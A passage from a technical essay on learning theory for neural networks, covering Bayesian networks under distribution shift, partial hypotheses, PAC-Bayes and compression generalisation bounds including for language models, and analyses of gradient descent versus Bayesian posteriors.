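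The learner did poorly on the distorted images even though the class contained networks that handled them well, as the MAP estimate shows. The data gave the learner no reason to prefer those networks. If it had kept receiving labels for the distorted images, the regret bound would still have held, though the bound allows a large loss just after the change.

On photographs, the Bayesian networks' probabilities reflected uncertainty better on average than the single network's, but much worse than the ensemble's when the photographs were strongly distorted.

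Izmailov and colleagues then designed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles on most of the distortions. This supports the sceptic's claim that the results depend mainly on the prior. It also partly answers his question about what an explicit prior could add, but only partly, because the new prior has mostly the same effect as the usual penalty in ordinary training.

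Another of their experiments is more like the tank photographs. They altered the training digits so that ten pixels revealed the correct label, then tested the networks on digits without this clue. Among convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the single network scored 49%, the Bayesian one 64% and the ensemble 73%. Among simpler, fully connected networks, the Bayesian one scored 91% and the other two 89%. A Bayesian network of that simpler type gets about 98% on ordinary digits, so it too had learned the false clue, and the new prior did not help.

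So the Bayesian learner inherited the spurious correlation, as the sceptic expected, and on distorted images it had an additional weakness that the ensemble lacked. These were small networks trained without the usual artificial variations of the images. Research on the problem continued in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) and *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022), so the 2021 scores may not represent the best Bayesian networks now possible.

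### Hypotheses about part of the world

A common objection to realizability is that a learner is part of the world, so it cannot contain a complete model of the world, including itself. The post that began the *Formal Solution* thread argues that the paper's imitator can be larger than the demonstrator it models. Even a learner that had to predict the whole world could still use a hypothesis about everything outside its computer, assuming the computer keeps working. If it does, this hypothesis is as true as one that also describes the computer.

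That removes the circularity but doesn't make a complete hypothesis any smaller, so bounds from partial explanations would still be useful. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* lists such bounds as an open problem.

The supermartingale argument partly solves this problem. Suppose a partial hypothesis forecasts some observations, such as the injuries in the factory example, but not others, such as the gauge. We discard it if, on the observations it covers, its total log loss ever exceeds the learner's by more than ln(1/δ). If all its forecasts are correct, the same proof as before shows that it is never discarded, with probability at least 1 − δ. When it also covers the harm in question, the highest estimate among the remaining hypotheses is a valid upper limit on the risk.

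Unfortunately, partial hypotheses also make false alarms easier to raise. In the earlier example, a partial hypothesis can predict that opening the valve will cause disaster and predict nothing else, whereas a complete hypothesis must also predict the rest of the data. The weight given to a partial hypothesis would therefore have to depend on how much it explains.

In Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can express partial knowledge. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered toss of a coin lands heads is the set of all distributions in which those tosses land heads, with no restriction on the odd-numbered tosses. Realizability then requires only that one of the sets contains the true distribution, however complicated the odd tosses are.

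The agent judges each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. A bet that pays 1 if an even toss lands heads is worth 1. A bet that pays 5 if an odd toss lands heads is worth nothing, because the set includes distributions in which it always loses. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least this worst-case value. An agent that doesn't know which set is right has to learn it, and the natural way to measure its regret is against the worst-case value it could have secured by knowing the set from the start. This target is weaker than the best reward possible in the real environment, and a large set can make it worthless. For example, if the risk of an action depends on the odd tosses, the only upper bound guaranteed to hold is 100%.

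Kosoy said in the thread that the aim was a hypothesis that models only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle. She thought the theory resolved many philosophical confusions, although some details still needed work. Christiano was fairly unsure whether it would work when the true hypothesis is missing. The agent also needs a prior over the sets, and Kosoy did not claim to know how to write down the right one. She thought specifying it fully would take researchers most of the way to artificial general intelligence.

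## What generalisation bounds hold for trained neural networks?

Generalisation bounds for trained networks normally assume i.i.d. data, and they limit only the average error on new examples from the same source. They do not assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth, so its absence doesn't invalidate them.

The easiest bound of this kind uses held-out data (examples not used in training), as in the calculation near the start, but theorists have put much of their effort into bounds that use only the training examples. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that this is because a test score measures a network only after training and gives little insight into why it generalises. A good bound would be a theory of when learning works, and could help engineers design new systems.

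### Counting what a class of networks can fit

The traditional method is uniform convergence. It looks for a margin of error that holds for every hypothesis in the class at once, and therefore for whichever one training selects. For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. In a class of |H| hypotheses, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting that chance to δ gives

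true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with 1.65 million 32-bit weights takes about 53 million bits to store, so ln |H| is about 37 million. With 50,000 training images, the margin is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points.

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are subtler measures of the size of a class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the best member of the class can match random labels on the given inputs. An experiment showed why neither measure helps with large networks.

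Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and trained the same networks on a copy with random labels. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, fitted both training sets perfectly. On test images it scored 86% after training on the true labels and 10%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, another network matched 95% of about a million random labels.

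A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples must allow the same gap between training error and true error for true labels as for random labels. With random labels, the training error is zero and the true error is 90%, so the gap must be at least 90 percentage points. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 90% for the network trained on true labels, although the measured rate is 14%.

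Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, about 103,000 weights are enough. The networks generalised fairly well without deliberate penalties on complexity, and most of them could still fit random labels when penalties were applied, so the penalties did not account for the good test scores.

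### Counting only the networks that training finds

When the labels are real rather than random, gradient descent arguably never reaches most of the functions the network can represent. Many later bounds therefore replaced the number of weights with measures such as how far the weights move from their starting values during training.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that these measures grow with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and updated the weights after every example. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7, but raised two published bounds by a factor of nearly 5. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of examples.

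They then showed that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself. In their simplest case, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and a very large number, D, that contain only noise. When a linear classifier is trained on m examples by gradient descent, its weights on the noise coordinates become the sum of the noise in those examples, with the sign reversed for one of the two classes.

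The classifier is correct when its score for the correct label is positive. The informative coordinates always add 4 to this score. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights. If D is 1,000 times m, this noise adds or subtracts about 1, so the classifier errs on about 4 new examples in 100,000.

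Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes each example's score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. This altered dataset is still exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction δ of possible datasets, but on all the others it must hold for every classifier in the class. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, on which it is always wrong although its true error is almost zero. These bad datasets make up more than a fraction δ of the possible datasets, so the bound must hold on at least one of them. It must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between a classifier's error on the dataset and its true error. This is so even if the class contains only classifiers that training finds and that generalise almost perfectly.

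Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, as many as 60,000 of them, though its error on random test points was low.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary between classes that is simple overall but has microscopic irregularities around the training data. These rarely affect predictions on new examples, but they make uniform convergence bounds too loose to be useful. The results cover particular settings and don't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty on the weights.

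### A bound that depends on a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds take a different approach to the size of the class. They charge a learner for how far it has moved from a prior, however many hypotheses the class contains. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The prior P is a distribution over networks that someone fixes before seeing the data. After training, the user picks any other distribution Q, which may depend on the data, and draws a fresh network from Q for every prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over m i.i.d. examples, for every Q at once,

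kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The errors here are averages over networks drawn from Q. The lowercase kl is the KL divergence between the distributions of two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are the two error rates. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart, so the inequality limits how far the true error can be from the training error.

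If a network is chosen before seeing the data and the examples are i.i.d., its training error is usually close to its true error. More exactly, the average of exp((m − 1) kl) over possible datasets is at most m. Since P doesn't depend on the data, the same bound holds when we also average over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P for the actual dataset is then at most m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The last step replaces P with Q, which adds KL(Q ‖ P), using the same inequality that Kakade and Ng used for regret.

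Suppose there are 60,000 examples, the training error is 2%, KL(Q ‖ P) is 6,000 nats and δ is 0.05. The right side of the bound is then (6,000 + 14) / 59,999 = 0.100. The kl between 2% and 15.1% is also 0.100, so the true error is at most about 15%, with 95% confidence. A looser version of the bound, based on Pinsker's inequality, gives 24%.

The proof doesn't require P to be a reasonable belief or any network to be correct. If the prior suits the data badly, Q has to move far from it to achieve a low training error. The KL term then rises and the bound becomes loose or vacuous, but it is still valid, and the user can see how loose it is. In the factory example, by contrast, the Bayesian harm estimate was a hundred times too low, with no sign of the error. Q doesn't have to be a Bayesian posterior; it can be a set of weights over the members of an ensemble.

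### The first useful numbers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights and were trained on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

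Dziugaite and Roy started from a network trained by stochastic gradient descent and added random noise of adjustable width to each weight, which gave a distribution over similar networks. They then trained the weights and the widths further to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which is legitimate because those don't depend on the data. A weight that can vary a lot without causing errors adds little to the KL divergence between the distribution and the prior. For one network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, about a hundredth of a nat per weight.

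The resulting bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the randomised networks' test error was about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the KL divergence was about 201,000 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it should be for a network that cannot generalise.

These bounds apply to a network that redraws its weights at random for every prediction, not to the original network, whose test error was below 2%. The original weights lie well inside the distribution used for the redraws, but a bound on the average error over that distribution does not bound the original network's error.

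### Bounds from compressed files

A related bound does cover a single network. If P gives a network h the weight P(h), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all networks at once,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the formula for a finite class with 1/P(h) in place of |H|. The term ln(1/P(h)) has the same form as the ln(1/w) that limits a Bayes mixture's regret, but here h does not have to be true for the bound to limit its actual error.

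*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to apply the bound to a network trained by any method, using its training error and its compressed file size. If the prior halves with each extra bit, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the file size in bits, plus a small correction. With 60,000 examples, keeping the bound within 15 percentage points of the training error requires a file of at most about 3,900 bits, or less than 500 bytes, whereas a million uncompressed 32-bit weights take up 4 megabytes.

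Such compression is sometimes possible. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. For comparison, the lowest measured error among Zhang's CIFAR-10 networks was about 11%. A compression bound applies to the network that the compressed file reproduces. If compression loses information, this network differs from the original, and its errors must be counted again.

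### Language models

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, present two further difficulties. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so they aren't i.i.d. Log loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give a probability near zero to the token that comes next.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes two 2024 papers in which Lotfi and colleagues derived generalisation bounds for large language models. The first paper treated whole documents as the i.i.d. examples. Since modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, it had to compress the models by a factor of more than 100, which severely reduced their performance. To put an upper limit on the loss, it mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all tokens. The second paper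 bounded the loss on individual tokens, using a martingale argument that allows each token to depend on everything before it. This gave it far more data points than treating each document as one example.

Finzi and colleagues tightened this second kind of bound. They considered models with N weights and D training tokens, where N/D is about 1/20, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing. If each weight is rounded to b bits, the cost per token is about

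C = (N/D) × b × ln 2.

The largest term in the bound is C ln V, where V is the number of possible tokens. Other terms account for the variation in the loss, the mixing with a uniform guess and the degradation caused by rounding.

In their typical case, with 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per weight, C is about 1/9 and the gap between training loss and true loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token. The older form of the bound gives about 3 nats for the same case. The training loss is around 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 14% for the correct token (as a geometric average). The bound therefore guarantees a true loss of at most about 3.8 nats, or a probability of about 2%. A uniform guess gives the correct token 0.002%, so the bound is far from vacuous, but the performance it guarantees is much worse than the model's actual performance.

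The bound was evaluated on the Pythia models, whose training data is openly available, at sizes from 70 million weights upwards. The largest model, with 12 billion, was left out because rounding its weights failed. The bound improved with size. Larger models had less variable losses, and their performance fell less when their weights were rounded, while the number of weights per token stayed the same.

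The bound applies to an altered copy of the trained model. This copy typically has 3 bits per weight and gives about a tenth of its probability to a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which makes it unsuitable for a product. The bound covers the expected loss if each token in the training data were drawn again while the text before it stayed the same, which is a narrower quantity than error on new text. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that a model that does well on this measure should also do well on complete new texts, but they note that the connection is not yet understood.

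More recent work tries to avoid counting weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of features active inside a model, about 10,000, instead of its billions of weights. It reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, against 15.62 bits for a uniform guess. This guarantees the correct token a probability of about 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a uniform guess and about 1 in 165 measured for the model. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 bits and 17.97 bits for a uniform guess. The GPT-2 bound became vacuous with a smaller calibration set.

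Bounds are easier to obtain if engineers leave the weights alone and use their data only to choose a prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. The class then consists of prompts. Under a uniform prior, a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a complexity term of 216 nats. With 100 labelled examples, this gives a margin of 105 points, which is still too large to be useful. If a better prior reduced the term to 20 nats, the margin would be 34 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) pursues more informative priors. Such a bound covers the unaltered model, provided it was not trained on the labelled examples.

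Researchers are also seeking bounds for ordinary, unmodified networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) states this aim in its title, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses surrogate models that are easier to certify. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. However, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best bounds for networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

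### Do these bounds explain why networks generalise?

Wilson thinks generalisation bounds explain a good deal about why neural networks generalise. In his view, Zhang's experiment shows only that the size of a hypothesis class is the wrong thing to measure. A learner can have an enormous class and still generalise if it prefers simple hypotheses among those that fit. He illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a much older Bayesian method, also reproduces Zhang's results on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

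Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalisation should distinguish real labels from random ones. PAC-Bayes bounds do so, since Dziugaite and Roy's error bound was 16% for real labels and vacuous for random ones. Wilson therefore concludes that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a learning algorithm can generalise well without a simple model class.

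Experiments gave reasons to doubt that complexity measures reliably predict generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks, and some failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures under many separate changes to the training set-up. In at least one setting, each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

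Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. They prove that no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight when the class of networks is large relative to the amount of data.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible images, the hypothesis class contains every possible labelling of them, and the learner is trained on 500. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and makes no errors. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the training data, so it gets about half of the unseen images wrong, an error rate of 25% over all 1,000. Someone who sees only the training set and the chosen labelling can't tell which algorithm produced it, so any estimate of the error rate from that information is off by at least 12.5 percentage points for one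 of the two algorithms.

Knowing the algorithm doesn't always make it possible to estimate the error from the training data. An algorithm that learns quickly must favour some hypotheses, and the data may fit one of those even when a different hypothesis is true. Gastpar and colleagues analyse a class of linear functions with 11 possible labels, where the learner's error is either zero or about 91%. For any method of estimating that error from the algorithm and the training data, the class contains a function for which the estimate is off by at least 45 percentage points on more than 40% of training sets.

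These theorems don't contradict Wilson, because they rule out bounds that are tight everywhere, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound can be tight on data that suit its prior and loose on other data. Gastpar and colleagues say that people may reasonably disagree about how far their results apply to published bounds. They also say one could argue that uniform tightness matters little if it's easy to check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network. They recommend stating which data or algorithms a bound is meant for.

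Nagarajan and Kolter's impossibility result is harder to dismiss, because they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples. They suggest that earlier bounds succeeded on altered networks because compression or added noise removes the microscopic irregularities. If so, a bound for the altered network leaves part of the original's behaviour unexplained. This may matter less for safety, since engineers could use the altered network if they accept its poorer performance.

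The bounds show that a network which fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but they don't explain why training finds such networks. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work, and Wilson lists it among the open problems. Singular learning theory, which studies how much of the weight space fits the data nearly equally well, offers a partial answer.

### Changes in the data, attackers and the system's own actions

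All these bounds limit the average error on data from the same distribution as the training data. In Izmailov's experiment, in which ten pixels revealed the label, a network that relied on this clue could have had a very low error bound for digits with the clue, and that bound would have held however badly the network did on digits without it.

A weaker form of the guarantee still holds under a mild distribution shift. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in training, the error rate in use is at most k times the original bound. A bound of 15% becomes vacuous once k reaches 7. If the inputs in use include kinds that never occur in the training distribution, k is infinite.

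An attacker causes a particularly unfavourable shift by searching for inputs on which the network fails. In the example with two spheres, every training point had a misclassified point only 0.1 away, despite the low test error. In 2024, Mustafa and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds on this kind of risk for networks with random weights. Such bounds apply only when the attacker alters each input within set limits, and they still assume that the original inputs are i.i.d.

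Rare disasters are hard to rule out even without distribution shift. In the earlier example, a guardrail that permitted a million actions had to limit the risk of each to one in a hundred million. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence from i.i.d. tests would take about 300 million examples without a failure. Bounds from training data need more examples, because they must also account for the network's complexity.

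A system that acts also changes its own inputs. An i.i.d. bound does not allow for this, unlike the Bayesian harm bound, which required realizability. Suppose a network imitates a human operator and errs on at most 0.1% of steps in the situations that the human's own behaviour produces. Until its first error, it stays in such situations, so the chance of an error within 100 steps is at most 10%. After that error, it may be in a situation the human would never have reached, and the bound no longer applies. With a per-step error bound of 15%, the same calculation gives no guarantee beyond six steps.

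This problem arises whenever a language model generates more than one token, because it then has to continue its own text. The bound of Finzi and colleagues covers predictions that follow text from the training data, and they suggest that bounding the gap in quality between model-generated and natural text may be more relevant.

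## Why is a network's posterior easier to analyse than its training?

Generalisation bounds put an upper limit on a trained network's error, but they don't predict which network training will produce. It is usually harder to prove results about that than about the posterior of a Bayesian learner with the same architecture. Even a network with two weights shows the difference.

The network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so it predicts abx. Suppose the inputs and the noise in the output y both have variance 1, and the true product ab is zero, so x has no effect on y. After n examples, the posterior is

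P(a, b | D) = prior(a, b) × exp(−½ Σ (yᵢ − abxᵢ)²) / P(D),

leaving out a constant. The right side contains only the prior and the data. To find out how much weight the learner gives to products above 0.1, we have to evaluate an integral. It may be a hard integral, but it has one answer.

The result of gradient descent also depends on where training starts. If the steps are very small and the data unlimited, a² − b² stays constant during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists this among several conservation laws for networks. Training that starts at a = 2 and b = 1 ends at a = 1.73 and b = 0. Swapping the starting values gives a = 0 and b = 1.73. If training starts at a = b = 1, both weights approach zero, and the product takes about 30 times as long to fall below 0.01 as it does from either of the other starting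 points.

The result of training also depends on the step size η. Gradient descent is unstable where the curvature of the error exceeds 2/η. At a = 1.73 and b = 0, the curvature is 3. Training can settle there with a step size of 0.5, but with a step size of 1, any small deviation of b from 0 doubles at every step. In ordinary training, the order of the examples and when engineers stop also affect the result. Proving something about the trained network requires following the path of training or finding another way to predict where it ends.

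### How quickly the error falls

Suppose the data come from a smooth function of p inputs, plus noise. The function's smoothness α is roughly the number of derivatives it has. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that no method can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than n^(−2α/(2α+p)) for all such functions, where n is the number of data points. With α = 2 and ten inputs, reducing the error tenfold at this rate takes about 3,200 times as much data.

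*Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning* (Polson and Ročková, 2018) proves that a posterior over deep networks concentrates around the true function at almost this rate. The networks use the ReLU function, max(x, 0), and most of their weights are zero. The prior picks at random which weights are non-zero and draws their values uniformly between −1 and 1.

The proof requires three conditions, none of which involves gradient descent. The main class of networks must not contain too many that differ noticeably from one another. The prior must put enough weight close to the true function, and it must put almost no weight outside the main class.

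Checking that the prior puts enough probability near the truth is mostly a matter of counting. Suppose a network with 1,000 non-zero weights out of a million approximates the true function well, even if each of those 1,000 weights changes by up to 0.001. The prior then gives this network and its variations a total probability of about e^(−14,800). Slightly more than half of the exponent comes from choosing the right 1,000 weights, and the rest from giving them the right values. By Kakade and Ng's inequality, this low prior probability adds at most 14,800 nats to the Bayes mixture's total log loss, or 0.015 nats per observation over a million observations.

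Polson and Ročková also put a prior on the network's width and the number of non-zero weights, so the learner doesn't need to know how smooth the function is. But their theorem measures the error only at the training inputs, so it does not directly cover new inputs.

*Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024), by Kong and Kim, removes the need for zero weights and allows other priors, including the bell-shaped ones that people often use. *Operator-Split Bayesian Learning for Elliptic PDEs with Unequal Interior and Boundary Data* (2026) uses their theorem to analyse networks that solve equations from physics.

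In all these results, the prior changes with the amount of data. For example, Polson and Ročková's networks get deeper as n grows. But a Bayesian learner is supposed to choose its prior before seeing the data and keep it. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, found fixed priors that work for networks with one hidden layer and functions with α at most 1. However, their method raises the probability of the data to a power below one, as in SafeBayes, and clips extreme predictions.

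It is an open question whether the result for squared error holds without clipping. With some priors, the average prediction may not exist. If a hidden unit is inactive on every training input, the data provide no information about its output weight, so that weight keeps its prior, whose spread may be infinite. The black corner pixels in the digit experiments caused trouble for the same reason.

### The best-fitting network and the one that training finds

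The network with the lowest training error can be defined as briefly as the posterior. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved near-optimal convergence rates for it. Polson and Ročková built on his work shortly afterwards. His theorem also covers compositions of simpler functions. If a function of ten inputs is composed of functions with smoothness α = 2 and at most two inputs each, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data instead of 3,200 times. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, obtained similar results without requiring most weights to be zero.

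A non-Bayesian method has much the same rates, so Bayes' rule alone can't explain why these proofs are easier. Non-Bayesian methods can also learn without knowing the smoothness in advance. *Nonconvex sparse regularization for deep neural networks and its optimality* (2020) proves this for networks that minimise the training error plus a penalty on non-zero weights, under some conditions on the network and the function. Both the posterior and these penalised networks are easier to analyse because a formula defines them.

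Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also applies to gradient descent, but its guarantee depends on Δ, the expected gap between the training error that a method reaches and the lowest one possible in the class of networks. If Δ is small enough, the method learns at the near-optimal rate. Otherwise, its error on new data is within a constant factor of Δ. Schmidt-Hieber left open how small gradient descent makes Δ, and gave only a heuristic argument that most local minima might be nearly as good as the global one.

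Other researchers have proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible training error in networks with far more weights than examples. These results do not complete Schmidt-Hieber's, because his result limits the number of non-zero weights. A network large enough to fit every example also fits the noise, and Kohler (2025) notes in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* that such networks can do badly on new data.

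Kohler himself proved a near-optimal rate for gradient descent in a special case. His network adds up the outputs of many small networks that run in parallel, and he chooses the starting weights, step size and number of steps to suit the proof. The proof has to follow the weights:

- They stay bounded during training, so the network remains in a class of limited complexity.
- A combination of small networks with bounded weights can approximate the true function well, and with high probability there is a good one close to the starting point.
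- Near the start, training behaves almost like gradient descent on a linear approximation of the network. That is a convex problem, with no bad local minima.

The same rate holds if gradient descent trains only the output layer and leaves the other weights at their random starting values. So the theorem explains how a large random collection of small networks can contain the ones needed for this rate, but not what deep learning gains by training the weights inside those networks.

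Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, extended the result to inputs that lie on a low-dimensional surface. A small colour photograph has 3,072 numbers, and for a general function of that many inputs with α = 2, reducing the error tenfold would take 10⁷⁶⁹ times as much data. If the photographs lay on a ten-dimensional surface, it would take about 3,200 times as much. The result also covers data whose dependence on the past fades exponentially. For composed functions, though, nobody knows whether gradient descent gets the faster rates without a network or a number of steps that grows exponentially with the amount of data.

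### Very wide networks

Both learners become much simpler as the number of neurons in each layer goes to infinity. A wide network with random weights adds up many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem its outputs follow a bell curve. Its outputs on several inputs are jointly bell-shaped, which makes the network a Gaussian process. The average prediction of the Bayesian learner is then

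f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where y is the list of training outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and k is the kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. K contains the similarities between pairs of training inputs, and k(x) those between the new input and each training input. I is the identity matrix. A similar formula gives the learner's uncertainty.

In the usual wide limit, training has a formula too. With a million neurons, a network typically multiplies their sum by 1/1,000 so that random contributions of size 1 give an output of about 1. To move the output by 1, training can change each output weight by just 0.001, because a million small changes in the right direction add up. The hidden layers also change very little, so a linear approximation around the starting weights remains accurate:

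f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

Here w₀ denotes the starting weights, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Training this approximation on squared error is a kind of linear regression. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, is ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀) for inputs x and x′. This kernel and the starting outputs determine the result of training.

We can see how the training path affects what is learned by splitting the training outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength κ that depends on the kernel. After time t (the number of steps multiplied by their size), gradient descent has left a fraction e^(−κt) of each pattern unlearned. The average Bayesian prediction leaves σ²/(κ + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. Suppose both learners have the same kernel, the noise variance is 0.1, and two patterns have strengths 1 and 0.01. The Bayesian learner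 leaves 9% of the strong pattern and 91% of the weak one. Gradient descent leaves 9% of the strong pattern and 98% of the weak one at t = 2.4, but almost none of the strong pattern and 37% of the weak one at t = 100. In this limit, stopping early has much the same effect as assuming more noise.

So the posterior isn't much easier to analyse than training in this case, and both analyses have the serious drawback that the hidden layers hardly adapt to the data. In practice, networks learn useful features, such as edges in photographs. Simon and colleagues conclude that the limit often overestimates how much data a network needs, but they cite recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, may take place close to this regime.

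If the network instead divides the sum by a million, each output weight has to change by about 1 to move the output by 1, and the hidden layers change as well. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was scaled down, its neurons' weights grew and lined up with those of the three target neurons, whereas scaling the output up left the weights almost unchanged, although the error still fell. Theorists can describe learning when the output is scaled down too, but they have to track how the whole population of neurons changes over time, which rarely gives a simple formula.

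An ensemble of very wide networks needs a separate analysis because its members start from different random functions. For Bayesian networks, researchers recover some feature learning by starting from the Gaussian process and adding corrections for finite width.

### Exact solutions

Deep linear networks have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. They can represent only linear functions, yet their error depends on the weights in a complicated way, as in the abx example. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved their training exactly in 2014, for inputs without correlations and starting weights lined up with the patterns in the data. Under these conditions, a network with two layers learns each pattern separately. If a pattern has strength s, and the network has learned an amount u of it, then

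du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Suppose two patterns have strengths 3 and 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. At t = 2, the network has learned 98% of the stronger pattern and 5% of the weaker one. It has learned half of the weaker pattern by t = 3.5, or by t = 6.9 if u starts at 0.000001 instead. Someone who stops training between these times will get quite different networks from the two starting values. In networks with nonlinear functions, gradient descent often learns simple functions before complex ones in a similar way, but the equations no longer have such a neat solution.

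Boris Hanin and Alexander Zlokapa solved the Bayesian version in 2023 for networks with one output. Their formulas give the posterior's predictions exactly for any training inputs, depth and widths, assuming Gaussian priors and no noise. The formulas don't require special starting weights, because a posterior has no starting weights. Hanin and Zlokapa also found that, with a lot of data, the important quantity is the effective depth, which is the number of hidden layers times the number of examples, divided by the width. A network with 10 hidden layers and 1,000 neurons per layer has an effective depth of 100 when it learns from 10,000 examples.

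Physicists have solved some nonlinear cases by assuming that the data come from a "teacher" network whose weights are drawn from the learner's prior. This assumption makes the calculations much easier because, given the data, the teacher and a network drawn from the posterior are statistically interchangeable, a fact known as the Nishimori identity. For example, the expected squared error of one network drawn from the posterior is exactly twice that of the posterior average. Doob's convergence theorem also treats the truth as a draw from the prior.

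Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová used this approach in 2023 for networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension, d. They found that when the number of examples is also proportional to d, linear regression predicts as well as the exact posterior. A Bayesian neural network therefore has no advantage until there are more examples. In 2024, Maillard and colleagues derived the lowest achievable error for networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation function when the number of examples is proportional to d².

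Barbier and colleagues extended the analysis to other activation functions in 2025. The learner learns only combinations of the teacher's weights until it has enough data for its neurons to start matching individual teacher neurons. Practical training methods may have difficulty finding these matching solutions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews the broader field.

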